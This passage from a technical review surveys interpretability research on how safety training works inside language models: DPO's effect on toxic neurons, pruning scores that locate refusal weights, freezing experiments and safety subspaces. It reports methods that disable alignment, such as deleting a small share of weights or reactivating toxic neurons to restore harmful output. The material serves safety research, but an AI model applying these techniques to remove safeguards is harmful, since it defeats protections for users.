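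Lee and colleagues found such a shift in GPT-2, which they call an offset, and traced it to many small changes in earlier MLP layers. Most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a changed value vector by a negative number reverses the change, so thousands of nearly inactive neurons each push the stream slightly in the direction of the offset. Llama-2 did not show this pattern. Instead, the gates in its MLP layers directly reduced the toxic neurons' activations.

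The researchers conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. To test this, they made a handful of toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2 easier to activate, and toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The intervention worked less well in Llama-2. DPO had lowered its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and reactivating a few neurons raised it to 0.244 at most, reversing just under half of the drop. The ability still survived DPO in both models, as the redirection hypothesis predicts.

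### From a change to an explanation

These experiments show that the activations of toxic neurons fell and that raising them makes a model more toxic, but they don't show that the fall is why DPO reduced toxicity. Suppose training lowers the toxic component of a model's final state by 12 units, with one neuron contributing 2 units and a thousand others contributing 0.01 each. The first neuron contributed 200 times as much to the reduction as any other, and turning it up far enough would bring toxicity back, but it accounts for only a sixth of the total.

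Activation patching can measure that share. The investigator takes the original model, gives a chosen set of neurons the activations they have after DPO, and leaves the rest of the model alone. If $T$ is the toxicity score, the share of the effect that those neurons explain is

$$\frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training each on the pairs from the earlier study. They first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe direction. In GPT-2, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210, while the patch reduced it to 0.465, so these neurons explain 24% of DPO's reduction (0.080 of 0.335). These scores aren't comparable with those of the 2024 study, which used a different classifier.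 The share was 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. When they counted only neurons that promote recognisably toxic tokens, 3 to 59 neurons remained per model, and these explained between 0.4% and 20% of the reduction.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues computed how much each MLP neuron adds along the probe direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less toxicity, and the others added more. The two changes largely cancelled, leaving a net reduction. The researchers sorted the neurons that added less toxicity into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation was positive or negative before DPO.

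The 2024 account covers only neurons that have positive activations and value vectors pointing towards toxicity. But a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity also adds to it when its activation is negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Across all four combinations of vector direction and activation sign, DPO lowered activations when the vector pointed towards toxicity and raised them when it pointed away.

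The table gives the share of DPO's effect that each patch explains, calculated from the published toxicity scores. Each row after the second adds one group to the row above.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 | Gemma | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 24% | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Adding: away, negative | 98% | 62% | 63% | 12% |
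| Adding: towards, negative | 105% | 74% | 85% | 41% |
| Adding: away, positive | 121% | 94% | 117% | 85% |

Patching all four groups together reproduces most or all of the effect in every model. However, the differences between rows don't measure what each group would do by itself, because neurons interact and Yang and colleagues added the groups in one fixed order. In Mistral, for example, patching 256 toxic neurons explained 16% of the effect, while patching the whole first group of about 70,000 neurons explained 2%.

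The high totals are also less surprising because the groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction, more than half of all MLP neurons, and the researchers chose them by looking at what DPO had done. Shares above 100% presumably arise because the patch leaves out the neurons that moved the other way. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. The results are therefore strong evidence that DPO's effect is spread over many neurons, but weaker evidence that these four groups are the natural way to divide them.

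Yang and colleagues also ran a harder test that used no activations from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, choosing the direction of each change based on the orientation of the neuron's value vector. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and slightly or clearly below it in the other three models. Many tiny coordinated changes can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

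The share of the reduction in toxicity attributed to toxic neurons depends on how one defines a toxic neuron and what one measures, but it was less than half in every version of the study. An early version, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%, and a later one, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), put it at 4.9%. Both figures come from adding up changes along the probe direction, whereas the published version measures toxicity in the patched model's text.

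### Checks from 2026

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tested the role of toxic neurons without using DPO. They switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium and in Qwen3-0.6B, and toxicity fell by only 0.08 and 0.04 respectively. The drop in GPT-2 Medium matches the one Yang and colleagues got by patching 256 neurons in the same model. Duan and colleagues argue that the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same toxic directions, and that several of these directions are shared across layers. If so, a subspace would be a better description than a list of toxic neurons.

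The changes are widespread but probably not uniform. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation, and called the shifts largely random. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2B and two sizes of GPT-2 and found a U-shaped pattern, in which DPO changed activations most in neurons that point strongly towards or away from toxicity and least in neutral ones. The two findings are compatible because a correlation coefficient measures straight-line relationships and can be close to zero for a U-shaped one.

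*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the 2024 study for the claim that DPO bypasses toxic regions, although, based on its own experiments, it treats toxicity as spread across layers. The 2024 study's finding that the toxic vectors survive DPO has held up. Yang and colleagues also found value vectors almost unchanged in all four of their models, but they revised the explanation for why toxicity falls.

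Nobody has shown that other preference-training methods work the same way. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general preference data instead of toxic text. In Llama-3.2-3B, both DPO and ORPO made it harder for a linear probe to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Yet the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, rose from 6.33 to 6.45 with DPO and fell to 2.12 with ORPO, so the loss of probe accuracy can't by itself explain the drop. Sinha and colleagues say they ran no causal tests, so their study only describes what changed.

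### Whether suppressing toxicity had a cost

Both main studies measured general language ability using the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and an F1 score for how many tokens the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the real continuation.

In the 2024 study, DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3 and left its F1 score about the same. Llama-2's perplexity rose by a similar proportion, from 6.1 to 6.6, but its F1 score fell by about 15%, from 0.227 to 0.194.

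Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the increase in perplexity look smaller than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the logarithm rose from 1.94 to 2.69, so perplexity roughly doubled, from about 7 to about 15. Mistral's perplexity rose from about 5.8 to 7.5. Gemma's rose by about 70%, but from a starting value near 100, which is implausibly high for such a model and suggests a problem with the measurement. Perplexity increased even though the researchers had tuned a penalty to preserve both perplexity and F1. F1 changed by no more than 0.004 in any of the four models.

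The doubling in Llama may have a cause other than learning to avoid toxic text. The preferred continuations in the training pairs came from GPT-2, a much weaker model, and training Llama to favour GPT-2's writing could by itself make it worse at predicting Wikipedia. A control run on pairs with no toxic text would separate the two possible causes.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that DPO halved Gemma-2B's toxicity on the standard prompts, from 0.486 to 0.244, without lowering its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge (41.8% before DPO and 42.2% after). However, multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal a decline in the quality of longer answers, and these small base models are too weak at mathematics and programming to provide much evidence about the reasoning losses in larger ones.

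Patching all four helpful groups lowered F1 in every model (from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2), while DPO left it almost unchanged. The neurons that moved towards toxicity during DPO may have offset damage that the helpful groups did to performance on ordinary text. But the patch also replaced each neuron's varying activation with a fixed average, which could lower F1 for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

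## Finding the weights that matter for safety and checking their overlap with capability

Researchers can check whether refusal uses the same weights as other abilities by setting some of a model's weights to zero, then testing both refusal and those abilities. A model with 7 billion weights has too many to test one at a time, so researchers use a method from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. They give each weight an importance score that estimates the effect of deleting it, delete the highest-scoring weights, and test the resulting model.

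### Importance scores

Take a prompt and a response, and let $L$ be the model's loss on that response. The gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight $w$ changes. Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss should change by about $-w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$. A pruning method called SNIP uses the average size of this change over a set of examples:

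$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|\,\right].$$

A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.05. The smaller weight matters more here because the loss is much more sensitive to it. The score takes little compute to calculate because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every weight.

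The score is only an estimate, because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes and deleting a weight may not be a small change. The score also treats each deletion separately, so two weights that can compensate for each other may both score low even though deleting both would do a lot of damage. Because the score uses an absolute value, a high score can mean that a weight makes the response either more or less likely.

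A second pruning score, Wanda, needs no gradient. It multiplies a weight's size by the size of the inputs it receives on the scoring examples, which estimates how much the layer's output would change if the weight were removed.

Scoring the weights on refusals alone would not isolate safety, because weights that help the model understand a request or write a grammatical reply can also score highly. The usual remedy is to score the weights again on ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and to subtract the weights that matter there. If $S_{\text{safety}}$ and $S_{\text{capability}}$ are the top-scoring weights on the two sets, the investigator keeps

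$$S_{\text{safety}} \setminus S_{\text{capability}},$$

the weights in the first group that are not in the second. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights, each group contains 50 of them, and 20 weights are in both groups. The subtraction leaves 30 weights, or 3% of the layer. The answer depends on both cut-offs, and raising the capability cut-off always leaves fewer weights.

### What deleting the weights did to Llama-2

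Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made it plausible that safety weights can be separated from capability weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2. Their safety set paired harmful instructions with the model's own refusals, and their capability set was a cleaned version of Alpaca without its safety-related examples. They call individual weights "neurons", a word that most other studies reserve for the values inside an MLP layer.

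After the subtraction, deleting less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 in the original model. When the researchers deleted the top safety weights without the subtraction, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Evidently, many of the weights that matter most for refusals are also needed for ordinary language.

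Random answers would score about 0.375 on average across the six tests, because three offer two options per question and the other three usually offer four. The model without its top safety weights therefore did no better than guessing. A drop from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about 40% of the original model's margin over guessing. The tests include no mathematics, programming or long answers, where safety training has caused some of its largest losses in capability.

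The attack success rate is also a flawed measure, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense. For the model with an accuracy of 0.35, the apparent loss of safety may be mostly a loss of the ability to write sentences. The result after subtraction is much better evidence, because the model in that case could still answer many ordinary questions.

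Two checks suggest that the scores contain real information about safety. Deleting 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and made the model less safe, while deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores kept accuracy above 0.5 and made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that change how it samples its answers. In the second check, linear probes on more than half of the model's attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the best of these heads removed refusal less cleanly than deleting the weights chosen by subtraction, so a head can carry information about harm without causing the refusal.

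Wei and colleagues then compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for capability in each layer. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), which for two sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If each set were an independent random 5% of the weights, a given weight would be in both with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and in at least one with probability $0.0975$. The expected IoU would be about 0.026, so even an overlap of 0.2 would be nearly eight times as large as chance predicts. The measured overlap rose sharply in some layers and was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. The lower overlap in MLP layers agrees with the toy-model evidence from Jain and colleagues that safety training can change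 the MLPs in a way that mostly affects unsafe inputs.

The study has no comparable figure for another skill, so it is hard to say whether 3% is unusually small. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million. The scores also come from the finished chat model, so they can't show whether safety training created the mechanism in these weights or the base model already used them for something similar.

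### Keeping the sign of the score

Two members of that team later worked on *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the ambiguity of the absolute value by keeping the sign of $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$. It scores weights on harmful answers instead of refusals, so a negative value means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. Keeping the sign matters when a weight has opposite effects on different examples. If its values on two answers are +0.1 and −0.1, the signed average is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.1.

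The researchers selected weights that support harmful answers, excluded those that also matter on Alpaca, and deleted the remaining selected weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In the Llama model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Most capability scores changed little. The largest drop was in instruction following, partly because the models began to refuse harmless requests.

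This percentage can't be compared directly with the 3% for refusal, because the two studies examined different behaviours. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers left the models able to refuse, recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Deleting the weights behind refusal left harmful generation intact, so the two behaviours seem to depend on largely different weights. Further training on harmful examples brought back most of the harmful answers, although some of these answers copied the form of harmful advice without its substance. The models had evidently kept much of the knowledge, as the redirection hypothesis predicts.

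In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge and could not remove it without damaging other abilities. Subtracting one set of weights from another therefore doesn't guarantee a clean separation. They also found that the weights behind two kinds of harm, malware and physical harm, overlapped substantially in Qwen2.5-14B, while the weights behind harm and those behind trivia questions hardly overlapped. The low overlap with trivia follows partly from the method, because they had already excluded the weights important on Alpaca.

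Separability also seems to depend on training. Reducing harmful answers by a given amount lowered accuracy more in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B than in the instruction-tuned versions. In intermediate versions of Olmo 3 7B, the researchers could impair harmful generation independently of refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once its refusals were disabled. These comparisons are consistent with safety training separating the mechanisms, but the later Olmo versions also had more training of other kinds. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could rule out this other training as the cause.

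### Whether different data select the same weights

If a model has a single safety region, an investigator should find roughly the same weights with two reasonable sets of harmful requests. Earlier work had mostly used one set. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, February 2026) tested four methods for selecting these weights, most of them with ten sets of safety data. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families and had between 2 and 13 billion parameters.

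The first method was Wei and colleagues' weight-level selection, using both SNIP and Wanda scores. The second was SafeNeuron, from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices that are consistently important across harmful requests. The paper found that these make up less than 1% of the model. NLSR selects the largest entries in the matrices of a LoRA safety update, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers.

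Li and colleagues divided the number of components shared by all ten selections by the number that appeared in at least one. They then removed the components that mattered for capability and repeated the calculation. The ranges cover the models and cut-offs they tried.

| Method | Overlap of ten selections | After subtracting capability |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP (single weights) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
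| Wanda (single weights) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron (rows and columns) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR (entries of a LoRA update) | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region. Their numbers support that conclusion, but an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.3 across ten sets indicates more agreement than the same value for two. With ten sets, a single selection can shrink the intersection by omitting a weight or enlarge the union by adding one. For example, if ten selections of 100 weights each have 85 weights in common and 15 unique to each, their union contains $85 + 10 \times 15 = 235$ weights. The ten-way IoU is then $85/235$, or 0.36, while the IoU of any two selections is $85/115$, or 0.74.

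Across ten selections, the top 5% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B had an IoU of 0.36. The weights common to all ten could make up anywhere from about 38% to 85% of each selection, depending on how much the remaining weights overlap. Chance cannot explain this overlap, because ten random selections of 5% would have an expected IoU of around $2 \times 10^{-13}$, and the expected number of weights common to all ten in a model of this size would be well below one. Much of each selection may still depend on the data.

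Random selection is also too easy a baseline. Both scores include the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so large weights are more likely to be selected whatever the examples are about. The effect is strongest for Wanda, which may be why its selections agree more than SNIP's do. Ten sets of harmless text would probably also produce overlapping selections, and comparing the safety overlap with theirs would show how much of the agreement has to do with safety.

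Subtracting the capability weights lowered the IoU from 0.36 to 0.23 for the top 5% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B. This fall is more revealing than the starting values. If the capability weights had been spread evenly through the selections, subtracting them would have reduced the intersection and the union by the same proportion, leaving the IoU unchanged. The weights shared between selections were therefore disproportionately ones that also matter for capability. In the example above, the IoU would also fall if the subtraction removed 50 of the 85 common weights but only 3 of the 15 unique ones in each selection.

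This complicates the result from Wei and colleagues. Their subtraction finds weights whose removal disables refusal with a moderate loss of accuracy, but a different set of harmful requests would select a partly different group. Both findings could be true if a model has several overlapping groups of weights, each of which is necessary for most refusals. Li and colleagues measured how much the selections overlap but did not delete each one to see whether the effect was the same, so their results provide little evidence of how well each selection works.

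The similarity of the datasets also affects the overlap. For most methods, one of the ten sets was the data from the original paper, and the other nine were samples with almost identical content from one larger collection. In Llama-3-8B, adding the last of the nine similar sets reduced SafeNeuron's overlap after subtraction by only 3.3%. When the researchers reversed the order and added the original set last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. If the overlap levels off as more datasets are added, this may only mean that the later datasets resemble the earlier ones.

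The researchers also built sets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. When two sets had more similar content, SNIP and Wanda each tended to select more similar weights for them, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Some of these correlations could be due to chance, since there were only ten pairs of sets, drawn from five categories. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so differences in content don't explain much of its instability.

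Another possible cause of the low scores for NLSR is the way LoRA stores an update. LoRA writes an update as the product of two smaller matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could make nearly the same change to the model while placing the largest entries of these matrices in different positions. If so, the IoU of 0.01 in Mistral would be due more to LoRA than to safety.

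Li and colleagues could not reproduce SafeLayer's exact boundaries for the safety layers, but they did confirm that a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in the middle layers for all ten datasets. To find where the safety layers end, SafeLayer scales the weights in a range of layers up or down and counts how many harmless requests the model refuses. The original evaluation code was not available, so Li and colleagues counted refusals with keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither gave the published number for Llama-2. With different sets of harmless requests, the count peaked at several different layers, although a single block of safety layers should produce one peak.

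### Safety neurons and the alignment tax

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that safety training changes most. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave each model general instruction tuning and then DPO on conversations about harmful topics. Their training method only rescales neuron activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each neuron keeps the same role and they can compare it before and after training.

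For each neuron, the researchers measured how much its activation differed between the instruction-tuned model and the DPO model while the model was writing an answer. They called the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) safety neurons. To test these neurons, the researchers ran the instruction-tuned model and replaced the neurons' activations at every token with those from the DPO model.

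According to the abstract, the patch restores 90% of safety performance. A stricter measure, also used in the toxicity experiments, is the share of DPO's improvement that the patch reproduces. Calculated from the published safety scores on BeaverTails, that share is about 102% for Llama, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it is between 71% and 82%. Replacing 20,000 randomly chosen neurons had no effect, but most of them had barely changed during DPO, so replacing them was unlikely to do much. The experiment shows that the largest changes account for most of DPO's effect on safety, but not that the neurons with those changes specialise in safety.

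Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found that the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This doesn't contradict the low overlaps that Li and colleagues found, because Chen and colleagues changed the seeds but kept the training data the same.

The researchers also used safety neurons to explain the alignment tax. They trained models on seven preference datasets, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons by how much each kind of training changed them. The safety and helpfulness rankings were highly correlated with each other, but much less correlated with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction. The safety and helpfulness groups shared about 15,000 neurons. If each group has 20,000 neurons, they would share only about 600 to 1,100 by chance, depending on the model.

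Chen and colleagues then swapped the activations of the shared neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. In the table, a higher harm score means the answers are less safe.

| Model | Helpfulness activations in the safety model | Safety activations in the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | Harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | Harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
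| Gemma-7B | Harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | Harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

In all three models, the swap improved either the safety or the helpfulness of answers and reduced the other. Chen and colleagues infer that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations in the same neurons.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers measured helpfulness on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests, where a refusal is almost by definition less helpful than an answer. They did not test whether the swap made the models worse at mathematics, coding or factual questions. Their "alignment tax" is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, not the loss of capability that most studies of reasoning models measure. If anything, the low correlation between the safety and reasoning neurons suggests that shared neurons do not explain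 lost reasoning ability.

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defined capability differently and found far less overlap. It scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by how much they contribute to safe answers when an adversarial prompt accompanies a harmful question, and again by how much they contribute to good answers to general knowledge questions. The study selected groups of roughly 500 to 2,000 neurons for each score, and between 64 and 104 neurons were in both groups.

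This model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Two random groups of 2,000 would share about nine, so an overlap of 104 would be around twelve times the number expected by chance, but only 5% of each group. If the smallest overlap, 64, belongs to two groups of 500, then those groups share 13% of their neurons, and adding the next 1,500 neurons to each group adds only 40 to the overlap. The overlap would then be concentrated among the highest-ranked neurons, which would fit the finding by Wei and colleagues that deleting the top safety weights without first subtracting those that also matter for capability ruins a model's language ability.

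Pan and colleagues also adjusted the activations of the selected neurons to make the model safer. With the number of capability neurons held at 500, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased refusals of adversarial harmful requests from 41% to 84%. It also increased refusals of ordinary Alpaca requests from 1% to 7% and made the answers less varied. The researchers attribute these side effects to the neurons the two sets share. They may be right, but changing four times as many neurons could damage the text even if none were shared.

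The overlaps of 75% in the first study and 5% in the second are compatible because the studies used different methods and comparisons. The first ranks neurons by how much training changed them and compares safety with helpful conversation, which resembles the safety data in format. The second uses gradients and compares safety with factual questions. Safety may share many neurons with responding to users in general and few with recalling facts.

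### Whether freezing the safety weights protects refusal

If refusal depended on a small, fixed set of weights, a developer could freeze those weights during later training and the model should keep refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

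| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but made almost no difference with 100, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the mechanism stays in place but stops receiving the inputs that activate it. In the toxicity experiments on GPT-2, DPO made toxic neurons less active by shifting the residual stream, while the neurons' weights hardly changed. Fine-tuning could turn off refusal in the same way by changing unfrozen weights in earlier layers.

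Other studies report better results. Zhao and colleagues say that their method, RSN-Tune, preserves safety during later fine-tuning by separating safety neurons from the neurons the model needs for general language. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, compared RSN-Tune with their own method, which uses a different importance score. They fault SNIP for assuming that each weight will change in proportion to its size, and for measuring the loss on a fixed response instead of the safety of what the model writes. Their score replaces the weight's size with an estimate of how much weights typically vary, and the loss with a judge model's verdict.

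The new score seems to find more sensitive weights than SNIP does. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding random noise to the top 1% of weights ranked by the new score raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 37.6% for the top SNIP weights and 15.6% for random ones. The scores are based only on safety data, without subtracting capability weights, so some of the top weights may also matter for other abilities, as with the top safety weights in Llama-2.

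For the freezing test, Qi and colleagues trained only 10% of the weights in each condition. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model started with an accuracy of 71.1% and an attack success rate of 15.0%. Training a random 10% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 26.1%, and RSN-Tune did little better, at 24.6%. Training the 10% with the lowest safety scores raised it only to 15.6%. Accuracy ended between 77.5% and 78.0% in all three conditions. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen2.5 models and on two other tasks.

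The random control condition shows that restricting the number of trainable weights doesn't by itself protect refusal. The result also shows that a model can get better at school mathematics through changes to weights that refusal isn't sensitive to, but not that its existing mathematical ability uses those weights.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Wei and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment let at least a third of the weights change, while Qi and colleagues left only the least sensitive tenth free. Freezing 90% of a model is very different from protecting a small safety region. The experiments also used different models, scores and training data, so it is not yet clear which difference matters most. In addition, importance scores measure sensitivity at the starting weights, and the curvature of the loss can make a weight more or less important as training changes the model.

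*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) returned to Llama-2-7B-chat and adapted the selection methods of Wei and colleagues to protect safety during GSM8K training. Freezing the selected weights preserved safety much less well than a method that first expresses the weight matrices in different coordinates and then chooses what to protect. The ranking of individual weights depends on the coordinates. For example, the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ has two sizeable entries, but a suitable rotation turns it into $(1, 0)$, which has only one. Similarly, a simple safety mechanism could look scattered across thousands of weights if it lies along a direction that is not aligned with the original coordinate axes.

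## Testing whether safety has its own subspace in the weights

Unlike a ranking of individual weights, a subspace doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A subspace specific to safety would also be useful, because a developer could remove the part of a later weight update that fell inside it and keep the rest. SafeLoRA and several similar methods rely on versions of this idea.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that found no distinct subspace for safety. Other groups report good results from training methods that treat safety and capability as at least partly separable. These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, mainly because they come from measuring different things.

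### Comparing an update with a set of directions

Ponkshe and colleagues used Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from those of the developer's aligned version. The resulting alignment update reflects instruction tuning as well as safety training. To get a purer safety update, they also fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracted the base weights from the result.

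SVD ranks the output directions of each matrix in such an update by how much they contribute. The first $k$ directions form the columns of $U_k$, and the matrix $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ projects onto the candidate safety subspace. The researchers can then take the weight update $\Delta W$ from some later fine-tuning and keep only the part inside the subspace, $P_k\,\Delta W$, or only the part outside it, $\Delta W - P_k\,\Delta W$. They add that part to the aligned model and test its effect.

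The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies inside the subspace:

$$E_k = \frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose ΔW has the rows $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and the subspace is the first output coordinate. The projection keeps the first row, and the ratio is $9/25$, or 0.36.

### The leading directions strengthen useful and harmful training

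In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. If alignment had a safety subspace, training on the harmful answers should push against it more than training on mathematics does.

The energy-kept ratio was about the same for the leading alignment directions as for random ones, and it rose linearly with $k$ for both kinds of update. However, the leading directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. The table shows the results when the researchers kept half of the available directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after mathematics training. Harm is the average score, from 1 (harmless) to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave the model's answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, after harmful training.

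| Model | Accuracy: before → full update | Leading half | Random half | Harm: before → full update | Leading half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
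| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In every model, the leading alignment directions made mathematics training more useful and harmful training more harmful than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions don't encode safety.

Both kinds of training show the same effect, but its size may differ. In Llama-2 7B, random directions reproduced about 25% of the rise in harm and the leading directions about 52%. For mathematics, the shares were 50% and 60%. In four of the five models, the leading directions had a bigger advantage for harm (22 to 33 percentage points) than for mathematics (9 to 14). This suggests that the leading directions may be partly specific to safety, but the evidence is weak because many of the accuracy differences are a single point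 after rounding, and a judge's score from 1 to 5 may not rise in proportion to accuracy.

The second experiment counts against that reading. The researchers added harmful examples to the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and trained on the mixture. In Llama-2 7B, this raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update that lay along the leading alignment directions, and both harm and accuracy fell. Harm fell at a similar rate to when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster, so targeting the alignment subspace was no better than removing random directions for filtering out the harmful part of the update.

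Several checks support the result. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores hardly changed under any projection, and the models consistently refused between 3% and 6% of harmless XSTest prompts, so neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the harm scores. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, did not separate the two in any layer. The pattern also held in a Llama-3.2 1B model that the researchers had trained for safety with DPO.

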